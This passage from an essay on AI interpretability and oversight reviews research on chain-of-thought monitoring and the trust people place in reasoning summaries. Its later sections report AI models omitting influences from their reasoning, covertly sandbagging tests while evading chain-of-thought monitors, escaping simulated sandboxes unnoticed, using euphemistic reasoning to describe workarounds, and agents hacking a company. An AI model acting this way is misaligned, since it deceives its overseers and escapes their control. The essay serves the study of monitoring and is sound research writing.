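Together they went from solving 13 of 52 puzzles (25 per cent) to solving 24 of 51 (47 per cent). Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept, and Schut and colleagues report a standard error of 0.12, which would make the gain very unlikely to be due to chance. That standard error looks too small. Scores can change only by whole puzzles, and no combination of eight rises and two falls with that average gives a standard error below about 0.3. The gain may well be real, but the evidence for it is weaker than the published standard error implies.

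The study also had no control group. A second group of grandmasters could have studied AlphaZero's play in random positions, as the comparison networks did. Without one, it is hard to know whether the players learned these particular concepts or just to look for strange moves. The later puzzles may also have been easier, although random assignment makes a large difference in difficulty less likely. Schut and colleagues accept that the second phase may have primed the players to look for counterintuitive ideas, but argue that players at this level do so anyway. That is a fair point, but the players had just missed three quarters of the puzzles, so even a vague hint could have helped.

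The players' comments suggest the ideas were unfamiliar. They called some of the moves "something new" and "not natural", and one described a solution as a "very nice idea which is hard to spot".

In one puzzle, White has a bishop to bring into play. The grandmaster put it on e3, near the centre, as ordinary principles recommend. AlphaZero first puts it on g5, inviting Black to chase it away by pushing a pawn to h6, and then retreats to e3. This gives Black a free move, but the pawn on h6 leaves Black's king less well protected. A few moves later, Black moves a knight, which opens a bishop's attack on White's queen. White takes the knight, lets Black take the queen, and then takes the bishop. By the usual count, White has given up nine points of material for six, with no immediate checkmate, and simply continues developing pieces. Schut and colleagues report that White is better in this position,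 but would be losing if the pawn were not on h6.

Another puzzle for the same concept begins with a quiet queen move. In one continuation, White later sacrifices a pawn near its own king, which players usually try to keep sheltered. The grandmaster who worked on this concept solved none of the four puzzles before seeing AlphaZero's play and two of four afterwards.

### What the players learned

Schut and colleagues suggest that the concept in both positions is to use tactical opportunities, created by the opponent's weaknesses, to achieve long-term aims, often while improving the position of White's pieces. They admit that the exact connection between the positions is not clear, and their description would fit a lot of good chess. They also found connections with the named concepts of gaining space and recapturing pieces, which help a reader to place the new concept but don't define it.

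The grandmasters may therefore have learned a skill without being able to explain it. Chess students often learn this way, by absorbing a pattern from puzzles that a coach has set on a theme. Such a skill could also help people oversee an AI, since someone with a feel for a system's choices may be able to predict them. But a feel for the moves is not legible in the sense used so far, because it gives other people no statement to read or check. The experiment also doesn't show that AlphaZero chose its moves because of *v*, since the researchers selected *v* only for separating the preferred lines from the rejected ones.

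The grandmasters' scores don't show how much of AlphaZero's knowledge people could learn, because the grandmasters saw only concepts that had passed the teachability test. Many of the candidates that failed were presumably noise, but a real concept too intricate for a student network to learn from a few examples would have failed too. The method also assumes that a concept corresponds to a single direction with few non-zero numbers. If AlphaZero has the kind of messy ontology that worried Christiano and colleagues in their vault example, with concepts spread over a long calculation, this search would miss them.

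Chess also makes teaching unusually easy. The players and AlphaZero have the same board, pieces and aim, so a player can follow AlphaZero's solution to a puzzle move by move. A player who doubts the queen sacrifice can play on and see what happens. The owners of the vault can't do this, because the outcome they care about is hidden from them.

Go offers evidence from many more players. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) quotes a researcher named Lanctot, who was delighted by a 2023 finding that human Go players had improved by learning from superhuman programs. In *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go*, Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues (2026) used a Go program to measure "strategic tension" in professional games from 1980 to 2026. This is an estimate of how strongly the fate of each group of stones depends on what happens elsewhere on the board. Tension in professional games rose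 to just below the level in games by Leela Zero, a strong neural-network program, and was highest in the years just after AlphaGo's 2016 match against Lee Sedol.

But the rise began around 2008, well before AlphaGo, so AlphaGo cannot fully explain it. Weaker Go programs were improving at the time, but the study is observational and cannot separate their influence from other changes in the game. Professionals also still make more mistakes as unresolved fights accumulate, while the strong programs' error rates stay low. These players seem to have learned to enter the kind of position that programs play, but not to handle it as well as the programs do.

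### Whether capable systems converge on the same concepts

AlphaZero rediscovered the value of a queen, which raises the possibility that any capable system will arrive at much the same concepts as people. The alignment researcher John Wentworth has argued for a version of this idea, called the natural abstraction hypothesis. Most details of an object don't affect anything far away. A balloon contains an enormous number of gas molecules, but someone across the room can predict nearly everything that matters about it from a few quantities such as temperature and pressure. These quantities are predictive because of how gases behave, regardless of the observer, so many kinds of mind should find them useful.

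If Wentworth is right, a predictor guarding a vault would probably have something close to our concept of a diamond, since a diamond's atoms move together and tracking each one separately would be wasteful. The ontology mismatch would be fairly mild for ordinary objects. But the hypothesis is much less reassuring about concepts that people have never needed or could not use.

AlphaZero is good evidence for the hypothesis because, unlike a language model, it had no human data to copy concepts from. However, people designed the game it played, and it had the same goal as human players, which was to win. McGrath and colleagues also found that separate training runs of AlphaZero could lead to different play. In the Ruy Lopez, a well-known opening, Black can bring out a knight or push a pawn on the edge of the board. Two of four trained networks gave the knight move a probability of about 90 per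 cent, while the other two gave it less than 8 per cent and strongly preferred the pawn move. Experts consider the moves about equally good, so the networks may have had the same concepts despite preferring different moves.

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) makes a bolder proposal about neural networks in general. Huh and colleagues argued that as networks improve, their representations converge on a shared statistical model of reality, which they compared to Plato's ideal forms. Their most striking evidence came from comparing image models with language models. A researcher can give an image model a set of pictures and a language model the captions, then check whether the items that lie close together in one model's activations also do so in the other's. Huh and colleagues found that this agreement grew as the models got larger.

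Part of that growth may be an artefact. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, showed that making a network wider or deeper can raise the usual similarity scores on its own. They corrected for this by shuffling the data to see what scores would arise by chance. After the correction, measures that compare the overall arrangement of the data showed little convergence. Different models still tended to have the same items as neighbours, but the distances between those items did not match. Two models might both place a photograph of a beach near other beaches, but at different distances. Gröger and colleagues named this more modest claim after Aristotle.

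The argument continued through the autumn. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) points out that the two kinds of measure differ in what they compare as well as in scale, which makes the contrast hard to interpret. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) attributes the missing global convergence to a detail of the correction. Researchers often compare many pairs of layers and keep the highest score, and correcting this maximum can remove the trend. Whether networks converge globally is therefore still an open question.

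Philosophers have objected more to the conclusion than to the measurements. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that different models' representations share a structure but rejects the Platonic explanation, partly because Huh and colleagues never make clear what the models converge on. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) objects to inferring a single underlying reality from agreement between models. For someone trying to interpret a network, whether the shared structure extends to the part of the computation they want to understand matters more than whether it is ultimately real.

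The evidence from language models is discouraging. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compares models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. On one common measure of similarity, untrained models with random parameters scored 0.864 and trained ones only 0.612, so a shared architecture alone can produce a high score. The models converged mainly in the layers that process the input, and this convergence did not extend to the reasoning that follows. It was also strongest on hard problems, where the models' reasoning failed. If larger models follow the same pattern, researchers will find it easier to recognise the input a model has processed than to follow what the model infers from it.

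## What users are shown: characters, summaries and dashboards

Most people who use a language model never see its activations. They see a chat window in which an assistant talks to them, sometimes with a summary of its reasoning and, in a few research prototypes, a panel that displays part of its internal state. Each of these leaves out nearly all of the computation behind it, and what it does show affects how much people believe the system. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) notes that ordinary chatbots hide the randomness in a model's output by showing only one of the replies it might have given, and that human-like features can lead people to trust a model more than they should.

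### The assistant as a character

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, February 2026), by three Anthropic researchers, presents a theory of what the user of an assistant is talking to. The theory starts from pre-training, in which a network learns to predict how documents continue. In one example story, Linda asks David to recommend her for a job, unaware that he wants it himself. To continue the story well, the network has to track what each of them wants and knows. It therefore learns to simulate many characters, or personas, including real people, fictional ones and robots from science fiction.

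After pre-training, a network can already act as a crude assistant if someone gives it a dialogue between a user and an "Assistant" and has it write the Assistant's lines. Developers then refine this character in post-training by reinforcing some replies and discouraging others. *The persona selection model*, a shorter account of the theory from Anthropic, says the user is talking "not to the AI itself but to a character". Marks and colleagues credit the idea to earlier writers and focus on the evidence for it.

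Some of the best evidence for the theory comes from side effects of training. Models that learn to write insecure code in answer to simple programming requests may start to say they want to harm people or take over the world. According to the theory, this happens because a person who slips security holes into someone else's program is probably malicious, so the training makes the Assistant more like a malicious character. The theory also explains why the model does not become generally malicious if the training prompts explicitly ask for insecure code, since supplying it is then no sign of malice. In a similar experiment, a model that had learned to use archaic names for birds went on to state that the United States has 38 states, as it did in the 1880s.

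Researchers have also found traces of characters in models' activations. In versions of GPT-4o that had become malicious, one direction was unusually active, and steering along it strengthened or weakened the bad behaviour. The same direction was active when the model read quotations from morally questionable characters in ordinary text. Another direction, which separates the Assistant from other characters, exists before post-training.

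Other behaviour is hard to link to any character. Models that are good at mathematics have stated that 9.11 is greater than 9.9. When someone asked Claude Haiku 4.5 whether 3 + 5 = 8, it reasoned that this was correct, answered that it was incorrect, then apologised and said it was true. Certain strings of gibberish can make a model comply with harmful requests. Marks and colleagues attribute such cases to the network's limitations. These limitations don't rule out a character, since an author who believes that water boils at 50°C will write characters who believe it too.

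This is plausible in each case, but it makes the theory hard to refute, because human-like behaviour supports it and strange behaviour is treated as a failed attempt to be human-like. Marks and colleagues do name one thing that would count against it: text that serves some purpose other than portraying the character, as if an author were hiding coded messages in the dialogue.

### The shoggoth and the operating system

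People who agree that the Assistant is a character can still disagree about what is playing it. A popular internet image shows a language model as a shoggoth, a tentacled alien, wearing a friendly mask. On this view, the network has goals of its own and plays the Assistant only to serve them, so it might stop in a sufficiently unusual situation. On the opposite view, the network is like an operating system running a simulation. The Assistant may have goals, but the network has none.

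Programs such as AlphaZero are a reason to take the shoggoth view seriously, since their training produced goal-directed behaviour that did not come from human characters. Marks and colleagues accept that enough post-training might produce such behaviour in a language model too. They think this is less likely at present, because pre-training has already given the network a flexible way to produce goal-directed behaviour and training tends to reuse existing abilities. Post-training also consists almost entirely of conversations, and it rewards replies that a helpful person could plausibly have written.

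Researchers can look for a shoggoth by checking what the network does when it is not writing the Assistant's lines. Marks and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 a request for a poem about cats without the formatting that marks a conversation. The model continued the text as if it came from a programming notebook, producing the technical data that would normally follow in such a file. A network that merely predicts text would behave this way, so they count the result as evidence against a strong version of the shoggoth picture.

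Another of their experiments is harder to explain as pure prediction. They wrote a message in which a user promises one of two tasks, depending on a coin toss, and cut it off just before the result. Heads meant a probability puzzle, a kind of task Claude Sonnet 4.5 likes, and tails meant helping to poison a city's water supply. When the model continued the user's message, the coin came up heads 88 per cent of the time and tails 1 per cent. Across 50 variants, the model gave its preferred result a substantially higher probability, while the same network before post-training usually gave both results about the same probability.

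The Assistant's preferences were therefore affecting the user's words. On the shoggoth view, the network itself has come to hold those preferences, while on the operating system view, the Assistant's traits have leaked into the other characters the network simulates. Marks and colleagues do not think the evidence settles which view is right.

The answer affects how much anyone can learn about a system by talking to it. If the operating system picture is right, a long and varied conversation is a reasonable way to find out what an assistant will do, much as an interview is with a person. It would be a poor way to find out how the network works, because the character's statements about itself need not describe the network. For example, a Claude model running a vending machine business told a customer it would deliver the goods in person, wearing a navy blue blazer and a red tie. If the shoggoth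 picture is right, conversation is also an unreliable guide to what the assistant will do, because the network could play the character convincingly throughout and still behave differently later.

Questioning could also fail without any hidden actor. Marks and colleagues imagine a network that can play Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge ends in 2020. Its developers train it to deny knowing what happened at the 2024 Olympics. It might learn to play a version of Alice who lies, or to switch to Bob whenever the Olympics come up. Bob doesn't know what happened, so questioning him would never expose a lie, even though the network contains the answer.

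Leading questions can prompt a model to claim a goal it probably doesn't have. When researchers started Claude Opus 4's reasoning for it with a remark about not revealing its secret goal, the model continued that the goal was making paperclips, a stock example from stories about AI takeover. Marks and colleagues find it extremely implausible that training gave the model this goal. A user who got the same reply might think they had exposed the model's true nature, when they had only prompted it to play a villain.

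### Summaries of reasoning

Users of the leading commercial models do not get to read the model's chain of thought, which may seem to offer a look behind the character. OpenAI's *Reasoning models*, Google's *Gemini thinking* and Anthropic's *Thinking* describe much the same arrangement for developers who build software on these models. On recent models, developers receive the answer and no readable reasoning by default. They can request a summary but not the raw text, although they pay for every token of it. *Reasoning models* was written around GPT-5.5, but OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* announces no change. People using the ChatGPT and Gemini apps see abbreviated paragraphs of reasoning, as *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (Chen, Gao and Liang, 2025) points out. OpenAI's gpt-oss, which anyone can download, is an exception. Software that runs it can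 return the raw reasoning, according to OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss*.

Anthropic has a different model write the summary, and the model that did the reasoning never sees it. Google calls its summaries "synthesized versions of the model's raw thoughts". The summariser is typically a cheaper and less capable model, according to *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (2026). The user therefore reads one model's summary of another model's reasoning, and that reasoning may itself misstate how the model reached its answer.

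OpenAI gives an example of a summary for the question "What is the capital of France?" In the summary, the model wonders whether to add a hint of the city's charm, then decides to be clear and direct. The answer is a single plain sentence. The summary sounds like a considerate person thinking aloud, but a reader can't tell how much of that was in the original reasoning.

The security writer Bruce Schneier (2026), in *Stealing AI Reasoning Traces*, quotes two of the companies' reasons for withholding the raw text: protecting intellectual property and limiting leaks of information. A competitor could use a strong model's reasoning to train its own model. The reasoning may also contain hazardous details even when the model refuses a dangerous request. Anthropic gives "preventing misuse" as a purpose of its summaries, and several of its models may refuse when a user tries to get them to include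 their reasoning in the answer. Omitting the summary as well lets the answer start sooner.

These are sensible reasons, but users can check very little. In June 2026 the blogger patrick looked for the model's reasoning in the logs of Anthropic's coding tool and found a 600-character encrypted signature but no text (*The text in Claude Code's "Extended Thinking" output is not authentic*, 2026). He warned readers to bear this in mind before promising anyone an audit trail. *Making AI's Thinking More Transparent* argues more generally that outsiders have few tools for judging whether a summary is faithful even to the full chain of thought.

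The little available evidence suggests that summaries omit a lot. *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* reports that Claude's hidden reasoning is about five times as long as the summary. Much of that reasoning may be repetition and dead ends, so the difference in length is weak evidence that summaries leave out anything important. But in 9 of 18 pieces of hidden reasoning from Claude Opus 4.8 on competition mathematics, the model stated the answer before deriving it. A summary that put the argument into a tidy order would hide this, and readers would miss a sign that the derivation may not be how the model found the answer.

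### What visible reasoning does to trust

Showing people more reasoning would help only if they could use it to tell good answers from bad ones. Chen and colleagues tested this by paying 752 people to act as hiring managers. Each candidate had scores for education and experience, and a hidden formula determined the right decision. Participants decided alone, saw an AI's recommendation and then decided again. After 20 candidates, they also saw a score for personality fit, which had the largest weight in the formula. The experimenters told them that the AI did not have this score. Some participants saw only a message that the AI was thinking, while others saw a brief or an extensive version of its reasoning.

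| | No reasoning | Brief | Extensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the AI before seeing personality scores | 88.7% | 90.0% | 90.7% |
| Agreed with the AI once they had the scores | 77.3% | 81.3% | 81.7% |
| Gain in accuracy from having the scores | 18.2% | 16.2% | 15.0% |

Agreeing with the AI was sensible at first, because it was more accurate than people who had the same information. Once participants had important information that the AI lacked, they should have overruled it more often. All three groups did, but those who saw the reasoning did so less and gained less from the extra information. The reasoning could not have given them grounds to discount the personality score, because the AI did not have that score. The effect is only a few percentage points on an artificial task, and experts making real decisions might behave differently. Shortening the reasoning made no significant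 difference to how often people agreed with the AI, so it is unlikely to solve the problem.

The problem also appears when people cannot check an answer themselves. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) used hard problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry. Seeing either the model's reasoning or an explanation written afterwards significantly increased people's trust in wrong answers, compared with seeing no explanation. Participants who saw the reasoning were good at recognising correct answers but poor at spotting incorrect ones, because the reasoning made them more confident in the model's answers generally.

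*Critical or Compliant?* (2025) tested how people respond to errors planted in a model's reasoning. How much they trusted the model depended mainly on whether they agreed with its conclusion, even when the reasoning was flawed. They were bad at noticing missing steps, perhaps because they assumed those steps were too obvious to mention. Readers of summaries may be especially prone to this, because summaries leave out most steps by design.

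A display can make people more wary, but that may not change what they do. *PaperTrail* (2026) tested an interface for answering questions about academic papers, which lists the claims in an answer alongside the evidence for them. The 26 participants reported less trust in the model than with an ordinary interface, but the study found no significant change in how much they relied on it. They may have been too busy learning the interface to revise much of their writing, or they may have trusted the interface itself and been less careful.

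### Dashboards of internal state

Summaries and explanations are still text that a model has written. In a 2023 essay, *The System Model and the User Model*, Fernanda Viégas and Martin Wattenberg argued that text was not enough and that AI systems should have dashboards, as other complicated machines do. They expected the system's model of itself and its model of the user to be most worth displaying. For example, a dashboard might alert an adult that the system was treating them as a child.

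In 2024 Yida Chen and colleagues, including Viégas and Wattenberg, built TalkTuner, a prototype chat interface. They trained probes on an open language model's activations to read its estimates of the user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status. A panel beside the chat showed these estimates in real time, and users could edit them to see how the model's answers changed. In a small study, people liked seeing the panel and felt more in control, and it helped them find biased behaviour.

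The controls are probably the most valuable part of the design. If a user changes the reading from "female" to "male" and gets different advice, that is some evidence that the model was using the user's gender. The probe's reading alone could not provide that evidence. A user who only watches the panel has to trust the probes, and may find a number on a dial more convincing than they should.

*Surfacing Neural Activations Over Multi-Turn Conversation Improves User Calibration* (2026) extends the idea to longer conversations and reports that showing people a model's activations over several turns helped them judge how its behaviour was drifting. Developers use similar readings in their own tests. Before releasing a model, Anthropic monitors probes for traits its researchers have chosen, including deception and evaluation awareness, which is a model's recognition that someone is probably testing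 it.

Each of these probes needs a category that someone has chosen in advance. If the model in TalkTuner had inferred that a user was lonely and easily flattered, and had adjusted its answers accordingly, the panel would still have shown only age, gender, education and status, with no sign that anything was missing.

How much this matters depends partly on which picture of the assistant is right. If dangerous behaviour comes from the character, Marks and colleagues expect its causes to be familiar traits such as ambition, paranoia or resentment. Designers could list these traits and train probes on the many examples in human writing. But Marks and colleagues also warn of a "streetlight effect", in which researchers find familiar traits mostly because those are the ones they can find. What a model learned from human text may be easier to interpret than what it learned later. Even a good probe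 for deception might miss the network switching from Alice to Bob, since neither of them is lying.

Instead of a fixed list, designers can use methods that look for categories in the activations or describe the activations in free text. Someone then has to work out what the categories mean, or whether the text is true.

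## Written reasoning, from hint tests to GPT-6 Astra

Users see at most a summary of a model's chain of thought, but the model's developer can read all of it and often has a second model, called a monitor, check it for signs of misbehaviour. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), a position paper with authors from several rival AI companies, called this a unique opportunity for AI safety, though an imperfect and possibly fragile one. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported, in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, that several of the properties that make monitoring possible were weakening.

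### Working memory or rationalisation

A transformer has a fixed number of layers, and only the token it picks passes from the last layer back to the first. If a calculation needs more consecutive steps than the layers can perform, the model has to write down intermediate results. To multiply two long numbers, for example, it might write out the partial products and then add them. The text then serves as working memory, and readers can see results that the answer depends on.

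Models can do other tasks without writing out their reasoning. In *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?*, Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2026) trained versions of a small language model with about a billion parameters either to answer at once or to write out steps first. On school mathematics problems, the version that answered at once got 25.5 per cent right and the version that wrote steps got 61.9 per cent. On multiple-choice common-sense questions, the version that wrote steps did slightly worse, getting 62.9 per cent right compared with 68.3 per cent.

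When a model can reach an answer without writing out its reasoning, its chain of thought may be a rationalisation, an argument for a conclusion the network had already reached for other reasons. Training does little to prevent this, because developers mostly reward good final answers and the text only has to help produce them. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) point out in *Monitorability Is Trainable* that such training can discard any detail that matters only to a monitor. Many chains are probably a mixture. For example, a model may need every line of its working to do a sum and still leave out why it chose to do that sum.

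### The hint test

Researchers test how often a chain of thought omits a real influence by asking a model the same question with and without a hint in the prompt, then comparing the two answers. The hint might be a leaked answer key or a remark from the user that the answer is probably C.

| Answer without the hint | Answer with a hint pointing to C | Does the case count? |
|---|---|---|
| B | C | Yes, because the answer moved to the hint |
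| C | C | No, because the model chose C anyway |
| B | B | No, because the hint did not change the answer |
| B | D | No, because the answer moved somewhere else |

For the cases that count, the researchers read the chain of thought written with the hint present and calculate:

disclosure rate = cases that count and mention the hint ÷ all cases that count

Software usually picks tokens with some randomness, so a few answers would change to C by chance. Ferreira and colleagues avoided this by always taking the most probable token. Other researchers estimate how often such changes would happen by chance and correct for them.

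The best-known results come from *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), in which Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested two models with six kinds of hint. When it used a hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet disclosed it 25 per cent of the time, and DeepSeek R1 did so 39 per cent of the time. The chains of thought that omitted the hint were longer on average than those that mentioned it, so brevity alone doesn't explain the omissions.

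A chain that omits the hint is incomplete, and if it presents another reason as decisive, it is also unfaithful. But copying a hint is about the easiest thing a model can do without working memory. Low disclosure rates therefore show that a reader can miss a simple influence. They are much weaker evidence that a model could work out a complicated plan without writing any of it down.

A reader can sometimes detect that a model used a hint even when its written reasoning doesn't mention it. In Ferreira and colleagues' tests on mathematics, a copied answer often failed to match the working above it, and a monitor could notice the mismatch. Monitors had less evidence on common-sense questions, because several lines of reasoning can plausibly support the same answer. A probe on the activations at the answer was the most consistent detector across both tasks. The researchers had trained these models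 to exploit hints, so the results show how easy the behaviour is to detect, not how common it is.

The newest large tests of this kind are in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), released with the model on September 3. OpenAI has a monitor read the chain of thought and judge whether a planted change in the prompt influenced the answer, rather than counting mentions of the change. The score depends on how many influenced answers the monitor catches and how many uninfluenced ones it clears, so a monitor that flags every answer gets no credit.

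Astra's chains scored lower than those of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on most tests. On health questions about the effect of a patient's opinion, the planted change shifted Astra's answers, but the chain of thought gave what OpenAI calls "an independent-looking rationale". This remained true when the researchers compared chains of similar length. Yet Astra's final answers to the same questions acknowledged the influence more often than Sol's did, so whether Astra seems more or less open than Sol depends on whether a monitor reads only the answers or only the reasoning.

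### Whether a reader can find the mistake

A chain of thought can record a model's reasoning accurately and still be of little use to a reader who can't tell that the reasoning is wrong. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) tested this with 237 solutions to difficult physics questions. They labelled the first false step, if any, in each solution, using physicists' judgements and a debate between AI models. Of the 154 solutions that reached the right answer, 24 contained a false step.

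Eight language models then looked for errors. They averaged 64 per cent balanced accuracy, a measure on which guessing scores 50. When the researchers also supplied the correct answer, the average rose to 80 per cent, but the gain in catching errors came from solutions with wrong answers. On the 24 solutions that had a right answer but a false step, there was no evidence that the models did better.

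Yeadon and colleagues then gave the monitors false answer keys. When the key matched a solution's wrong conclusion, the monitors flagged the solution 66 percentage points less often than when they had the true answer, and did worse than with no key. When the key contradicted a sound solution, flagging rose by 58 points, and in most of the newly flagged cases the monitor said a particular step in the middle of the argument was wrong. The monitors evidently relied on whether the conclusion matched the key, then named an error to explain any mismatch.

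*Critical or Compliant?* found that people also tend to judge reasoning by its conclusion. Using experts doesn't fully solve this problem. In a pilot for the physics study, pairs of annotators agreed 86 per cent of the time on whether a solution contained an error, but only 43 per cent of the time on which step contained it. When only the AI can answer a question, nobody has a trusted answer key, so the monitor has to do the harder job of checking the argument.

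### Wording that drifts from ordinary English

Readers also need to understand the words in a model's reasoning, but training that rewards answers doesn't specifically encourage a model to keep writing like a person. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Schoen et al., 2025) reported that OpenAI's o3 used words such as "disclaim", "overshadow" and "vantage" in its chains of thought in ways that didn't fit their ordinary meanings. Some of these words may have had a consistent meaning that a patient reader could learn, while others may have been little more than noise.

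More recent models also leave words out. A published sample from GPT-5.5 includes the line "Need comply. But analysis can be minimal." According to AISI's assessment in the Astra system card, Astra's style is more compressed than GPT-5.5's or Sol's. People can generally follow it, but it contains more unclear phrases. AISI expected more context to clarify some of these phrases but not others. It also had early evidence that the reasoning becomes harder to read in the later turns of a long task.

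Readable wording can also mislead. In one of OpenAI's tests, models face programming tasks that they can't complete within the rules. Sol tended to describe its workaround as bypassing the constraint, whereas Astra often presented the same kind of workaround as a normal way to organise code. OpenAI considers this consistent with more motivated reasoning, but not proof that Astra was hiding anything. Euphemism may be harder to deal with than strange vocabulary, because a reader who sees "overshadow" where it doesn't make sense at least knows that it needs explaining.

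Other developers report a milder version of the problem. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) quotes Google DeepMind's assessment that its Gemini 4 Argon is "more challenging" to monitor than past models, although the model's chain of thought is still legible and informative.

### Solving more without writing

A model that needs less working memory can also leave more of its reasoning unwritten. AISI measures this with competition mathematics problems, each rated by how long a strong student would take to solve it. It then finds the difficulty at which a model that must answer immediately gets half of them right. In September, AISI put this level at 30.9 minutes for Astra and 3.6 minutes for Sol. Its December figures were about 40 minutes for Astra and at most 6 minutes for the models tested before it, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控*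 (2026), a Chinese news article.

These are large jumps for one generation. They may be somewhat inflated, since AISI warned in September that Astra might have been trained on some of the problems. The minutes also measure a student's working time, not the model's.

Much of the drop in Astra's scores came from missing text rather than false text. Its chains were shorter than Sol's and more often empty or nearly so. When OpenAI compared longer chains of the same length, the gap largely closed on several tests. Astra's actions were easier for a monitor to judge than Sol's, though part of the improvement came from quirks of the tests. A monitor that saw both reasoning and actions still generally did worse on Astra than on Sol.

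Astra can also control what it writes in its chain of thought much better than earlier models could. OpenAI tests this by giving models instructions about the chain of thought, such as avoiding certain words or using only lower-case letters. Among chains of 750 to 1,250 tokens, GPT-5.5 Thinking followed the instruction 1.7 per cent of the time, Sol 16.1 per cent and Astra 60.9 per cent. When asked not to reason about a question on a historical official, Astra wrote about sunlight crossing a wooden desk and then gave the right answer. That question probably needed little working memory, but the example shows that the written text can have nothing to do with the answer.

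In March, OpenAI researchers Korbak, Carroll, Baker and colleagues had judged that this kind of control was "unlikely to currently pose a major risk" to monitoring. They had proposed measuring it as an early warning, and six months later the measurement provided that warning. AISI found that recent models were better than older ones at leaving out specified content when asked, but struggled to keep doing so over tens of thousands of words. Its tests used explicit instructions, and it gave no figures for how often models do this in ordinary use.

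OpenAI also told models to do badly on a test on purpose and hide it, a behaviour researchers call covert sandbagging. A monitor reading only the chain of thought caught nearly all of Sol's deliberate errors on a set of multiple-choice questions, but fewer than 11 per cent of Astra's. OpenAI concluded that it would probably be unable to catch Astra reliably if the model tried this unprompted.

Monitoring worked much better on tasks that Astra couldn't do without written reasoning. OpenAI gave it secret mathematics problems to solve during a programming job. It chose problems that normally took Astra at least 1,000 tokens of output. A monitor with access to both Astra's reasoning and its actions detected the secret work every time. OpenAI found no sign that Astra could hide necessary reasoning in unrelated text, and inferred that the danger may be largely limited to misbehaviour that needs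 no chain of thought.

The September blog post *Astra is hard to monitor* disputes this inference. A plotter who knows the police will read his notebook can still use it for train times, and a model could likewise write down the innocent parts of a task and reason silently only about the incriminating part. This seems right, so how long a model can reason silently doesn't firmly limit what it could do unnoticed. But the more complicated the incriminating part is, the harder it should be to leave out of the written reasoning.

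Monitors that don't read a model's reasoning can also miss misbehaviour. In another AISI experiment, models tried to escape a simulated sandbox, a closed environment that restricts what a program can reach, while a monitor watched only their actions. According to 凤凰网, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards turned off escaped the weakest sandbox undetected in 45 per cent of its attempts, compared with under 15 per cent for earlier models. That figure excludes the 64 per cent of runs in which it refused to try, so it escaped undetected in about 16 per cent of all runs. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complex actions.

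In May, *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues) drew on interviews with 25 experts to assess how oversight was likely to change. By December, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) had reported that many of the properties oversight depends on were weakening, "some faster than we anticipated".

### Reasoning in vectors

Some research models reason in vectors (lists of numbers) rather than text. In latent chain-of-thought designs, the model feeds its last activation back in for several rounds instead of turning it into a token, then writes its answer in ordinary text. These models need fewer steps because an activation can hold more information than a token, but they leave no written reasoning for people to read.

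Ferreira and colleagues studied two such designs. In CODI, one network acts as both teacher and student. The teacher writes out its steps, while the student works in vectors and learns to match the teacher's activations just before the answer. SIM-CoT adds a decoder that learns to turn each vector into the corresponding written step. On the school mathematics problems, CODI got 55.5 per cent right and SIM-CoT 56.1, so the vectors provided about four fifths of the benefit of writing out the steps.

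The researchers expected that monitoring might work less well, but found that its success depended more on the task and on access to the model's activations than on whether the model reasoned in words. The probe on the answer worked for both kinds of model. Monitors that read text decoded from the vectors did as well as those reading ordinary chains of thought on mathematics, but not on common-sense questions.

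This is encouraging but limited evidence. The models were small and their reasoning took only a few steps. The probe needed labelled examples of the behaviour it was meant to detect, whereas people can read a chain of thought without knowing in advance what they will find. Both designs also learned their vectors by imitating a model that wrote readable steps. If a system learned to reason in vectors by trial and error, its steps might not correspond to anything a person would write.

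A less radical design, called recurrent depth or a looped transformer, passes the text through some of its layers several times before producing a token. The model still writes a chain of thought, but it can do more computation between tokens. Davies and Bearman, whose survey runs to October 2026, say no frontier model has been confirmed to use latent reasoning.

### The dispute over Astra

Around Astra's release, Amir Efrati of *The Information* reported that the model used recurrent depth, citing a person with knowledge of its development. Davies and Bearman note that OpenAI has not categorically confirmed this. Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, responded to the report within hours, saying that the depth of computation in its current models, including Astra, was "within a factor of two of GPT-4".

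OpenAI has published little about Astra's training. Its system card describes reinforcement learning, in which the model tries different strategies and training strengthens what works. Astra's control over its chain of thought grew during this stage, which had not happened with earlier models. OpenAI is "fairly confident" that it put no significant direct pressure on the content of the chains, and "quite confident" that changes in architecture don't explain the increase in control. It found that this control rises with the ability to solve problems silently, but was still investigating the cause.

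After the first report, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, said that Astra "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date". His main fear, quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*, was that OpenAI or its rivals would extend the technique until models reasoned almost entirely in activations. He had recently helped investigate an incident in which OpenAI's agents hacked the company Hugging Face, and the investigators had relied heavily on the agents' chains of thought. His colleague Buck Shlegeris argued that a company with this architecture could always greatly increase the recurrence.

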